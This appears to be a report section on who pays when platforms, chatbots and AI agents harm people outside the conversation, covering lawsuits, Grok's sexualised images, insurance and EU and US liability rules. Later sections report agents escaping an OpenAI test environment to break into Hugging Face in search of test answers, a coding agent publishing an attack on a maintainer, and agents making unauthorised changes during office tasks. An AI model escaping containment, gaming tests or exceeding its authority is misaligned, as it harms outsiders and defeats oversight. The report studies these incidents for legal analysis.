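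In May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. In *Patterson v. Meta*, survivors and relatives of the victims alleged that several platforms had defective designs that addicted the gunman and fed him racist material. A trial judge let the case go ahead, but a New York appeals court dismissed the claims against the social media companies in July 2025 by three votes to two. The two dissents gave the plaintiffs a right to appeal to the state's highest court.

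The Los Angeles plaintiff and the Buffalo families both complained about addictive design, but only the Los Angeles case reached a jury, partly because the harms happened in different ways. A teenager can lose sleep to an endless feed whatever is in it, so the judge in Los Angeles could ask the jury to consider features such as endless scrolling and to disregard the harm done by other users' posts. An addiction to harmless videos would not have given the Buffalo gunman a reason to kill anyone. The families' case depended on racist material that other people had posted, which brought it under Section 230.

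Users sometimes get past the immunity even when their claims depend on the content. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let her mother sue, reasoning that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. The Buffalo majority objected that if recommendations are the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect them. On that view, a platform wins under either the immunity or the First Amendment, whether a user or an outsider sues.

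Bekavac and Mayer argue that audits of the code could help separate a platform's own choices from its users' posts. An audit might show, for instance, that a boost for paying accounts caused a dangerous post to spread. That finding would help a plaintiff show what the company did, but it would not settle whether the law protects the company's choice.

Even without immunity, outsiders would have to prove that the feed caused the crime. The gunman chose to kill, used several websites and might have found the same material elsewhere. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook had radicalised the killer. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claims and that she had not shown a close enough causal link. The young woman in Los Angeles also faced questions about causation, since her unhappiness could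 have had other sources. But her lawyers only had to connect the apps to her own health, not to another person's decision to kill.

Duty is another difference. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court found no duty requiring the companies to remove customers who used their services for crime. School districts ran into a related problem when they sued over the cost of helping students who cannot stop using social media. The Los Angeles judge dismissed their claims in 2024 because the schools' losses came from injuries to other people. A federal judge in California allowed similar claims a few months later, so this part of the law is unsettled.

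Immunity is the first obstacle for most outsiders in the US. The Rohingya women faced it when the Ninth Circuit treated promoting posts as part of publishing them. Removing immunity would mainly help outsiders who also have good evidence of causation. In *Taamneh*, the family lost without any ruling on immunity, although their claim was about knowingly aiding terrorists, and a negligence claim would require less. The Ethiopian case in Kenya has unusually direct facts for causation because the posts had identified the victim.

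### Liability or revenue?

Revenue is the simpler explanation for what these rankings reward. More visits and replies give platforms more time to show adverts, and platforms would want both even if they paid in full for every harm. Facebook's choice in 2020 depended on visits, and the reported account of the experiment doesn't mention lawsuits.

Revenue also explains why the rankings can disappoint users themselves. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. X's ranking was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

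But liability still affects how much revenue a company will give up. Suppose the stronger version of Facebook's experiment would have cost 100 million dollars a year in lost advertising and prevented 500 million dollars of harm to outsiders. Facebook would profit from adopting it only if outsiders' exposure weight were above 0.2. If the weaker version cost nothing, Facebook would profit from it at any weight above zero. The company's actual choice is consistent with a low but positive weight, but equally consistent with managers who cared about outsiders and had a firm rule against losing visits.

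X's code offers more direct evidence that a legal rule can change a feed. The August 2026 release contains a filter for that year's Brazilian elections, which keeps certain posts out of recommendations while treating posts from followed accounts differently. According to the blogger, a programmer quoted the relevant statute in a comment just above the filter. Another part of the code protects advertisers by rearranging the ranked posts so that adverts appear only beside ones that are safe for brands. The formula had no term for elections or advertisers, and X added separate code to protect both.

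The verdicts and settlement of 2026 could provide a better test. They make it more expensive for platforms to keep teenagers scrolling but do little to raise the cost of recommending a false accusation to adults. If liability matters, the first changes should appear in teenagers' feeds, in the features the plaintiffs sued over. Outsiders might still benefit a little, because teenagers who spend less time on an app also see fewer rumours about other people.

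## Chatbots, image generators and agents: harms to people outside the conversation

Section 230 probably does not protect a chatbot's developer, because a chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a recommender system ranks what other people have posted. Someone harmed by an answer may therefore have a better case than the Buffalo families did. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that chatbots are starting to count as products in US litigation. But outsiders have no more influence on how developers train these systems than the baker has on how X ranks posts.

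*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorted publicly reported incidents by victim and found that most harmed people or organisations that were not using the system. Non-users' share of all harms, reported or not, may be smaller, because a fake nude picture is more likely to make the news than a bad answer that one user acts on.

### What users' ratings leave out

The users and raters who compare a chatbot's answers can easily overlook harm to outsiders. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter about a disputed deposit. One draft accuses the landlord of lying. It is worth 5 units to the tenant but does 8 units of harm to the landlord, who is honest. A milder draft is worth 4 and harms nobody. If $u$ is the benefit to the user, $h$ is the harm to the outsider, and $s$ is the share of that harm that raters take into account, training rewards each draft by

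$$R = u - s\,h$$

The accusing draft scores $5 - 8s$ and the milder one scores 4, so the accusing draft ranks higher whenever $s$, the weight raters give the landlord, is below one eighth. A small weight would be enough to reverse the result, but raters can't apply even that if they don't know the accusation is false.

The deposit letter is an example from *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how far assistants trust their users. The study describes cases with "third-party stakes", in which the consequences fall on a specific person and the assistant has only the user's account of what happened. The landlord cannot correct that account or rate the answer. The requests that developers train on also leave out the landlord's interests, since users don't ask a chatbot to protect a landlord they are about to sue.

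Written rules partly make up for this. OpenAI's Model Spec mentions non-users. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, compares the model to a contractor who "won't violate safety codes that protect others." The same guidance generally treats harm the model causes directly as worse than harm it helps someone else cause. This distinction is sensible, but it gives the landlord less protection because the tenant, not the model, sends the letter.

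### Do models favour the user?

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested how chatbots respond when a user wants something that is bad for someone else. They used clinical guidelines and similar sources to build 450 cases in which a caregiver (a parent, pet owner or adult child) asks a chatbot about a patient's care. In some conversations the caregiver states no preference, while in others the caregiver keeps asking for a worse option, such as unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who spits up. An AI judge checked up to five replies for inappropriate advice.

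The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's advice became inappropriate within five replies. It includes only cases that the model had answered well when the caregiver first asked neutrally.

| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3 | 70.2 |

The real effect may be smaller than the AI judge's ratings suggest. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 conversations and, on a matched subset, found increases of 20 and 17 percentage points, where the AI judge had found 47.

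Mishra and colleagues also took 112 cases about older people and had either the patient or the patient's adult child make the same bad request. Across models, the request raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models therefore protected an absent patient about as well as a user. Equal protection is not quite enough, because a son who refuses a treatment for his mother is risking her health rather than his own. The models asked what the patient wanted, or suggested finding out, in only 13 percent of their inappropriate answers to caregivers.

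Developers can reduce the problem with little effort. In the cases about children, adding an instruction to put the patient's care first lowered Sonnet's failure rate from 57 to 42 percent when the caregiver pressed for the worse option. But these patients have a caregiver who presumably loves them, so the results may not carry over to strangers.

*Social Priors* (2026) measured favouritism more directly, by having models choose between pairs of tasks that would help different people. On the study's scale, the original model preferred helping its user to helping a third party by 1.57. If the two tasks were otherwise alike, it would choose the user's about this often:

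$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.57}} \approx 0.83$$

Preferring to help with its user's work is part of an assistant's job, and is different from being willing to hurt someone else. The gap shrank to 0.15 in a retrained version labelled "antisocial", but that version was also less inclined to help anyone.

Agents can also take unauthorised actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office-style tasks and found that they made an unauthorised change in 15.2 percent of runs. About half of those runs had effects visible outside the user's own systems. Three quarters of them still achieved the user's goal, so a developer that measured only task success would have counted them as successes. Many of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and on the clear ones only 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

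Experiments that compare a user with an outsider facing the same harm still seem rare. The comparison by Mishra and colleagues comes closest, and it found no clear bias against the outsider.

### Who pays under the contracts

Some outsiders, such as copyright holders, have considerable power over AI developers. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic paid authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Business customers feared that copyright holders would sue them too, over what a chatbot wrote for them, so developers promised to cover the cost. Microsoft did this for its Copilot products in September 2023, and OpenAI did it for its business customers that November. These promises give developers more reason to stop their models from copying protected work, so customers' fear of being sued also helps protect copyright holders.

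For other harms, the contracts often shift the cost to the customer. OpenAI's December 2024 terms required businesses to cover OpenAI's costs if outsiders sued over how those businesses had used its services. The terms also capped what OpenAI would owe a user at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater.

Such terms do not bind people who never agreed to them. Suppose a small business uses a chatbot to write an article that falsely accuses the baker of theft, and he wins 200,000 dollars from the developer. The developer can try to recover the money from the business, but if the business has only 10,000 dollars, the developer bears the other 190,000. If the business could pay in full, it would have a reason to demand a safer chatbot, as in Hay and Spier's model. The baker is at greater risk from a law that lets him sue only the user, who may be unable to pay.

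xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried to make a user answer for what its Grok chatbot produced. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse images. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was facing suits at the time that argued the opposite.

### Grok and the borders of the law

Many of those suits arose after users of X began asking Grok, in late December 2025, to undress people in photographs. Someone could reply to a woman's picture with a request such as "remove her clothes", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. The women had not agreed to this, and the people in the photographs did not need to have an X account.

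The French nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images, using posts from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent showed people in "minimal attire" and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 percent appeared to be minors (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of 23,000 or more sexual images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated from a sample.

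X tightened its limits in stages as governments put more pressure on it.

| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | X threatens to punish users who request illegal images |
| 9 | X limits image requests in public replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the UK regulator, opens an investigation |
| 13 | The US Senate passes a bill that would let victims sue |
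| 14 | California announces an investigation, and hours later X announces new limits |

X's first response blamed users and, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, offered no apology for what Grok could do. Its second response left large gaps because, TechSpot reported, free users could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its app. The British government complained that X had turned making unlawful images into "a premium service".

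Under the changes announced on 14 January, Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. X would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal."

Reporters disagreed about what X's announcement meant. The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* called it confusing. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, thought even the editing ban applied only where such pictures were illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* took the editing ban to be worldwide and only the ban on generating new images to depend on national law. This last reading fits X's wording best.

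The limits did not cover everything xAI offered. A day later, Gizmodo used Grok's separate website to generate a picture of Musk in a bikini. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still there.

A limit that applies only where the images are illegal is unusually direct evidence about the effect of legal exposure. The software and the humiliation of the woman in the picture are the same everywhere, and the most obvious difference is the company's potential liability. This is close to the test that Casey's thought experiment suggested, except that it compares places instead of dates. X also said that illegality was the criterion, so we don't have to infer it from the software's behaviour.

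The block apparently depended on the user's location, not the woman's. Someone in a country without such a law could still generate a picture of a British woman, and she would suffer just as much from it. X's legal risk explains this design much better than concern for the woman does.

There are other explanations, though. X may sincerely believe that legislatures, not companies, should decide what people can create, and Musk had accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Ofcom had said that platforms could protect people in the UK without restricting what users elsewhere could see. These pictures may also cause the most public anger in the countries that ban them, so concern for its reputation could lead X to restrict them in similar places.

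The worldwide editing ban also suggests that X did more than the law required in some countries, although a single rule may have been easier to enforce. X mostly faced investigations, fines and national bans, so the episode is strong evidence that legal exposure in general affects what an AI system will do to strangers, but weak evidence about the effect of damages paid to victims.

xAI may later have to pay damages to Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, who is suing the company over sexualised images that Grok's users made of her. They included a video showing the preparations for a sexual assault (InternetUA, *Порушення закону. Британська депутатка подала до суду на xAI через відверті зображення*, 2026). She argues that xAI misused her private information and broke data protection law, even though its users requested the images. She also wants the court to order permanent safeguards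 in Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images after a victim complains, but the order Asato seeks would stop Grok from making them, which would also protect women who never sue.

The city of Baltimore, a group of teenagers and the writer Ashley St. Clair have sued as well. xAI responded by suing St. Clair, arguing that the terms she had accepted as a user required her to sue in Texas, an argument that a woman who had never used X or Grok would not face.

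### When a chatbot's user hurts someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI also faces claims over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the shooter's account the year before but had not told the police.

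Families of users sued earlier. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024, and a judge let most of her claims go ahead. The company and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide.

Both kinds of plaintiff have to prove that the chatbot's answers influenced the user. As in the lawsuits over recommendations, an outsider also has to show that the company owed the victim a duty and that the killer's own choice doesn't relieve it of liability. Evidence is also harder for an outsider to get. Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone, while Adams's estate says OpenAI refused to hand over her son's full chat history.

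Adams's estate still has some advantages over the Buffalo families. Section 230 is less of an obstacle, and the conversations were about Adams herself, which makes harm to her easier to foresee than an attack on strangers in a supermarket.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the ban suggests that OpenAI had noticed a danger. Holding it liable for failing to act on what it noticed could give companies another reason not to look for dangers. A duty to call the police about every violent message would also have drawbacks, because most people who write such messages never attack anyone.

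### False answers about strangers

A chatbot can also harm an outsider when its user is neither malicious nor deluded. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly described a German publisher as running subscription scams under changing names. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a Munich court held Google directly liable in a judgment dated 28 May 2026. The court treated the summary as Google's own content rather than as a list of links to what others had written, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

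German courts previously held search engines liable only after someone told them about an obvious violation, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Under that rule, Google had no legal reason to prevent the first false statement about anyone. The new ruling could give it one, but so far the court has only temporarily ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. Google says it will appeal, according to Security Management.

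*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users can check the summaries for themselves. The argument is especially weak when the victim is an outsider, because the publisher loses business whenever a searcher does not check.

Schneier also describes two Canadian cases that show the difference between customers and outsiders. An Air Canada customer relied on a discount that the airline's chatbot had promised, and a tribunal made the airline honour it. He knew what the chatbot had said because he was in the conversation. Google's summary falsely identified the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he found out after organisers had cancelled one of his concerts. His Ontario lawsuit is ongoing.

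Schneier cites tests in which about a tenth of the summaries contained mistakes. Most mistakes are harmless, but Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If one search in a million produced a damaging falsehood about somebody, there would be more than 5 million such falsehoods a year.

### Agents that attack outsiders

Agents can harm people through their actions as well as through false answers. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a volunteer software maintainer who rejected a coding agent's contribution in February 2026. The agent then wrote and published an attack on him, reportedly without its operator reading it first. A California law, AB 316, prevents developers and users from escaping liability merely by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it does not settle how they should divide liability between them.

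AI models can also harm outsiders before they are sold. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation, and the models had no buyers who could have demanded more safety on its behalf.

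California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during testing and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from such experiments. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem and that the suit unfairly singles it out.

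The state is asking for 2,500 dollars per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would be

$$80 \times 2 \times 2{,}500 = 400{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

That sum is trivial for OpenAI, but a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests its models. An order to slow down testing could cost the company far more than the penalties.

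Low exposure probably does not fully explain the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself, which the company had strong reason to protect. This suggests that OpenAI underestimated its models or did not know how to contain them. If even a careful developer could not have contained them, a negligence rule would leave the victims to bear the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne urges AI companies and their customers to consider this problem.

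## Changing who pays: liability reform and insurance

Under strict liability, Hugging Face could claim damages for the July break-in without showing that a more careful company would have contained the agents. In the earlier example of a million-dollar harm to a stranger, the developer expected to pay 81,000 dollars, partly because only half of the victims who got as far as proving their case succeeded. If strict liability raised that share to 80 percent, with the rest still unable to prove causation, the expected payment would rise to 129,600 dollars and the exposure weight from about 0.08 to 0.13. If every victim also had the right to sue, including those with purely financial or emotional losses, the weight would reach about 0.22. Victims would still fail to trace half of the harms, and damages would cover only part of each loss.

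Applying strict liability only to AI could also leave outsiders worse off where the AI replaces something more dangerous. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers do $100,000 of harm to cyclists but pay for only $15,000, because they pay only when they are at fault and can afford it. Over the same distance, robotaxis do $20,000 of harm and pay for all of it. The robotaxis are safer but have the larger liability bill, which raises their fares and keeps some passengers in human-driven cars. The problem disappears if human drivers must also pay in full, so this is an objection to uneven rules more than to strict liability.

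Strict liability could also encourage defensive design. A developer might refuse useful requests, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the programming lessons, because it would be liable for a bad answer but not for a refusal.

### Paying the state instead of the victim

Strict liability can fail even among self-driving cars, for a less obvious reason. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) models a world in which every car drives itself. In the model, each accident involves two cars and costs each owner $25,000. Car makers compete, buyers know how safe each model of car is, and owners choose their cars and mileage independently of one another.

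If A and B collide under ordinary strict liability, each pays the other 25,000 dollars. Both end up 25,000 dollars worse off, exactly as they would without any liability, although the accident did 50,000 dollars of harm. In one of Shavell's examples, A can spend 1,000 dollars on a safer car and prevent an expected 0.025 accidents:

$$0.025 \times 50{,}000 = 1{,}250 \qquad 0.025 \times 25{,}000 = 625$$

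The safer car saves society 1,250 dollars but saves A only 625, so A doesn't buy it.

Making the manufacturers pay does not help. A's manufacturer charges A per mile to recover what it expects to owe B, while B's manufacturer covers A's own losses. A still faces a cost of 25,000 dollars per accident.

Shavell proposes that owners pay the damages to the state. A would then bear his own loss and pay the state for B's, $50,000 in total, so he would buy the safer car. He would also drive less. In the example, driving an extra 1,000 miles causes $750 of expected harm, but under ordinary strict liability A would count only $375 of it. The scheme works equally well if manufacturers pay the state and pass the cost on by the mile. A negligence rule would make the cars in the model safe enough, but people would drive too much because nobody would owe damages for accidents between well-made cars. Shavell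 also doubts that real courts could judge every design decision, such as whether a car's sensors should detect black ice.

The scheme does much less for the cyclist on the narrow road, because it corrects a problem that arises when each party both causes and suffers harm, and a cyclist does little damage to a car. Ordinary strict liability already makes the car's owner or maker pay for most of the loss. Shavell accepts that strict liability with a defence for the victim's own carelessness may work tolerably well where injurers and victims are different people. His scheme would leave cyclists to pay for their own injuries and also charge them, through the state, for any damage to the car. He expects victims to carry their own insurance, but some will not.

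An advantage of payment to the state for other kinds of AI harm is that it does not require a victim who is willing to sue. If false search summaries cost a million people 20 dollars each, none of them will hire a lawyer, even though the total is 20 million dollars. But the state would have to learn of the harm. Shavell points out that both parties to an accident would want to hide it, since both would owe money and neither would receive any. He thinks the scheme suits self-driving cars because their systems will record crashes electronically, but there is no such record when a baker loses customers because of a rumour.

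### Charging the business that uses the AI

When a business uses somebody else's AI and it causes harm, the law could make either the business (the operator) or the developer pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the two rules in a model of an expert, such as a doctor or an architect. The expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one that is worth more to the expert but may do even greater harm to somebody else. The expert can buy advice from an AI system, which sometimes hallucinates, or makes something up. Its advice is then no better than a coin toss. Checking the advice costs money and catches only some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but buyers see only the general state of the technology, not what this developer has spent.

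If the operator is liable, it checks the advice whenever checking is worth the cost to society. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it owes no damages and cannot charge for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator may grow careless, because following the AI's advice shifts the damages to the developer. An operator concerned about its reputation can be more careful, and sometimes so cautious that it avoids useful risks.

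De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can do better than developer liability only when it leads operators to check the AI. In their numerical example, this happens when the AI gives the right advice between about 57 and 83 percent of the time before any extra investment. Above that range, developer liability does better because checking matters less and further improvement matters more. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

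A compromise would make the developer liable only if the operator had checked the AI's advice. But operators might then check merely to escape liability. In the model, when a risk is worth taking even without advice, operators have the most reason to do this when checking is least likely to catch a mistake. A hospital could end up paying doctors for reviews that protect it from liability but are unlikely to catch mistakes.

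These results assume that whoever is liable pays for the whole harm. If victims usually collect only a tenth of their losses, operators have too little reason to check and developers have too little reason to invest. The results also assume that buyers can't see the developer's investment. If buyers could see how accurate each system was, operator liability would give both operators and developers the right incentives, which is close to Hay and Spier's result for users who can pay in full.

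Because many users cannot pay in full, Hay and Spier would make the manufacturer cover the rest. In *Benavides*, if the victims' whole loss was about $130 million and the driver could pay $1 million, Tesla would owe $129 million in compensation under this rule, instead of the $43 million that followed from the jury's division of blame. Tesla's exposure weight for the crash would then be about 0.99, even without punitive damages.

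Tesla would also have to pay most of the damages when a driver was liable for flooring the accelerator, so careful buyers would help pay for reckless ones. A small team that publishes its model's weights for free can't turn away reckless users and has no sales to cover the cost, so it might stop publishing. Exempting such teams would protect useful research, but the victim of a user who has no money would again collect almost nothing.

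### When the harm is larger than the payment

Making the developer pay what the user cannot works only if the developer has the money. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a single developer that sells an algorithm to $N$ identical households. The developer chooses how novel to make it. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. The developer suffers from them as much as one household does and ignores what everyone else suffers. If $u$ is the algorithm's total benefit and $h$ is the harm to each household, the developer releases it when $u > h$, but society gains only when

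$$u > (N+1)\,h$$

With 99 households, the developer counts a hundredth of the harm. Under full liability, the developer would count all of it and, in the model, would then make every decision correctly.

Guerreiro and colleagues next cap the developer's damages at the revenue the algorithm earns in the same period. Suppose an algorithm will bring in $100 million, which is also its full value to users. It has a 10 percent chance of doing $2 billion of harm and is otherwise harmless. The expected harm is $200 million, so nobody should release it untested. But under the cap, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million in damages and would release it anyway.

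If a trial on a few households reveals the 2 billion dollars of harm, the developer knows that it would have to hand over all its revenue, so it would gain nothing from a wider release. Capped liability therefore works only once the danger is known. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a government should both require trials and hold developers liable. Requiring government approval for release is not enough, because developers would still make their algorithms too novel.

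The model's most doubtful assumption is that even a tiny trial reveals all the harm. A week's trial of a feed would probably not reveal that it makes users more hostile over several years. The model's cap on what a developer can lose is also too high for a developer that has already paid its revenue out to shareholders when the victims sue, or that gives its AI model away, and too low for a company with large assets from other products.

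Compulsory trials also delay harmless products. Guerreiro and colleagues think this delay does little harm when a trial is short compared with the time people will use the product. But the delay is a bigger problem for a small company that may run out of money before its trial ends than for a large one.

### When insurance makes developers safer

Insurance could provide the money that a developer lacks. Ramakrishnan's developer is worth 5 billion dollars and might cause a catastrophe costing 200 billion. The table assumes that the law requires this developer to buy insurance that pays victims up to 50 billion. It gives the developer's total expected cost, in millions of dollars, when the premium equals the insurer's expected payout and when the premium is fixed at 500 million whatever the developer does.

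| Safety programme | No insurance | Premium follows risk | Fixed premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Basic | 60 | 510 | 510 |
| Advanced | 75 | 300 | 550 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 250 | 700 |

Without insurance, the developer chooses the basic programme. If the premium depends on the risk, it chooses the comprehensive one, which is also best for society, even though the policy covers only a quarter of the possible harm. If the premium is fixed, the developer does best with no safety programme. Victims of a catastrophe would then receive ten times as much money as without insurance, but a catastrophe would be twice as likely.

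Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard. The law would have to require the insurance. Without it, the developer's expected cost is 60 million dollars, so it would not choose to spend 250 million.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can make a company pay part of each loss, inspect its work, refuse to insure it, or deny a claim if it broke the policy's safety rules. Some have also paid for safety research. Others have set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

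According to the paper, insurance is likely to help most with catastrophic accidents that do not arise from customers' use of a product, because the market puts little pressure on companies to prevent them. Insurance is therefore a better remedy for harm to strangers than for harm to customers. The paper proposes requiring a few major AI developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies typically exclude. One specialised insurer would provide this cover, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since such an insurer might add little outside money or scrutiny.

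Limiting the requirement to large developers would spare small ones the premiums. But it would be hard to price a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and a single insurer would have no competitor to expose its mistakes. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may gain from more AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

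Insurance also depends on liability. If a false accusation costs a developer nothing in court, its insurer has no reason to prevent one either.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Companies must pay for harm caused by defective products even if they took reasonable care.

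Any individual injured by a defective product can claim compensation, even if they didn't buy it, so a cyclist has the same right as a passenger, but a business such as Hugging Face cannot claim. The harms covered include psychological injury and property damage of any amount, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Under the old rules, victims could not recover the first 500 euros of property damage.

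The Directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay when the agent injures someone, even if the company was not at fault, but that this rule does not apply when the agent loses someone's money. The baker who loses customers to a false accusation would therefore need another kind of claim. The woman in a fake sexual image might have a claim under the Directive if she suffered a medically recognised psychological injury, but she would also have to show that the image generator was defective.

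Victims will find it easier to prove their cases. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and present it in a form people can understand. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, the court can presume either or both. The victim must still show that the presumed fact is likely, and the company can try to disprove it. These changes mainly reduce the discount for difficulty of proof in the chain described earlier. They do little for victims who never discover that an AI system was involved, although Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* notes that people whose injuries take years to appear will have longer to claim.

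According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a company can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to provide security updates while it still controls the software. For a developer that updates its model every month, these rules could matter more than those on the original release.

Companies still do not have to pay if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, a defence that could matter a great deal for AI. The test is what science could have found, not what the company knew, so a company can't rely on the defence merely by refusing to look. But a developer could argue that nobody knew how to predict its model's behaviour. Member states can exclude the defence, as Finland does, while Germany keeps it for almost all products.

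The new rules will take effect at different times in different member states. Reed Smith counted three that had changed their laws by August 2026: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken earlier steps, and five had made no known public progress. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Courts generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it, so a victim's rights may depend for a while on where the harm happened.

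The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that might have narrowed the gaps in the Product Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. According to De Chiara and colleagues, it would have introduced a presumption of fault against operators of AI for a broad range of harms. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants them to cover testing and development too. That would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because the Product Liability Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But rules on how companies must behave do not necessarily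 compensate the people those companies injure.

### American bills in both directions

The AI LEAD Act, one of several proposals before the US Congress, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. The act would settle the argument over whether software is a product, but victims would still have to prove that a defect caused their harm.

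The CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they take AI developers to court (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Of the American proposals, it comes closest to remedying the gap between customers and non-customers.

A third bill, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, followed the summer's AI hacking incidents. It would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). If the criminal penalties reached individual executives, they could deter even a company too poor to pay damages. They might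 also discourage companies from reporting incidents, as Cruise's exposure seems to have done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse. President Trump said in September that the government's existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign new AI rules (凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), citing Reuters).

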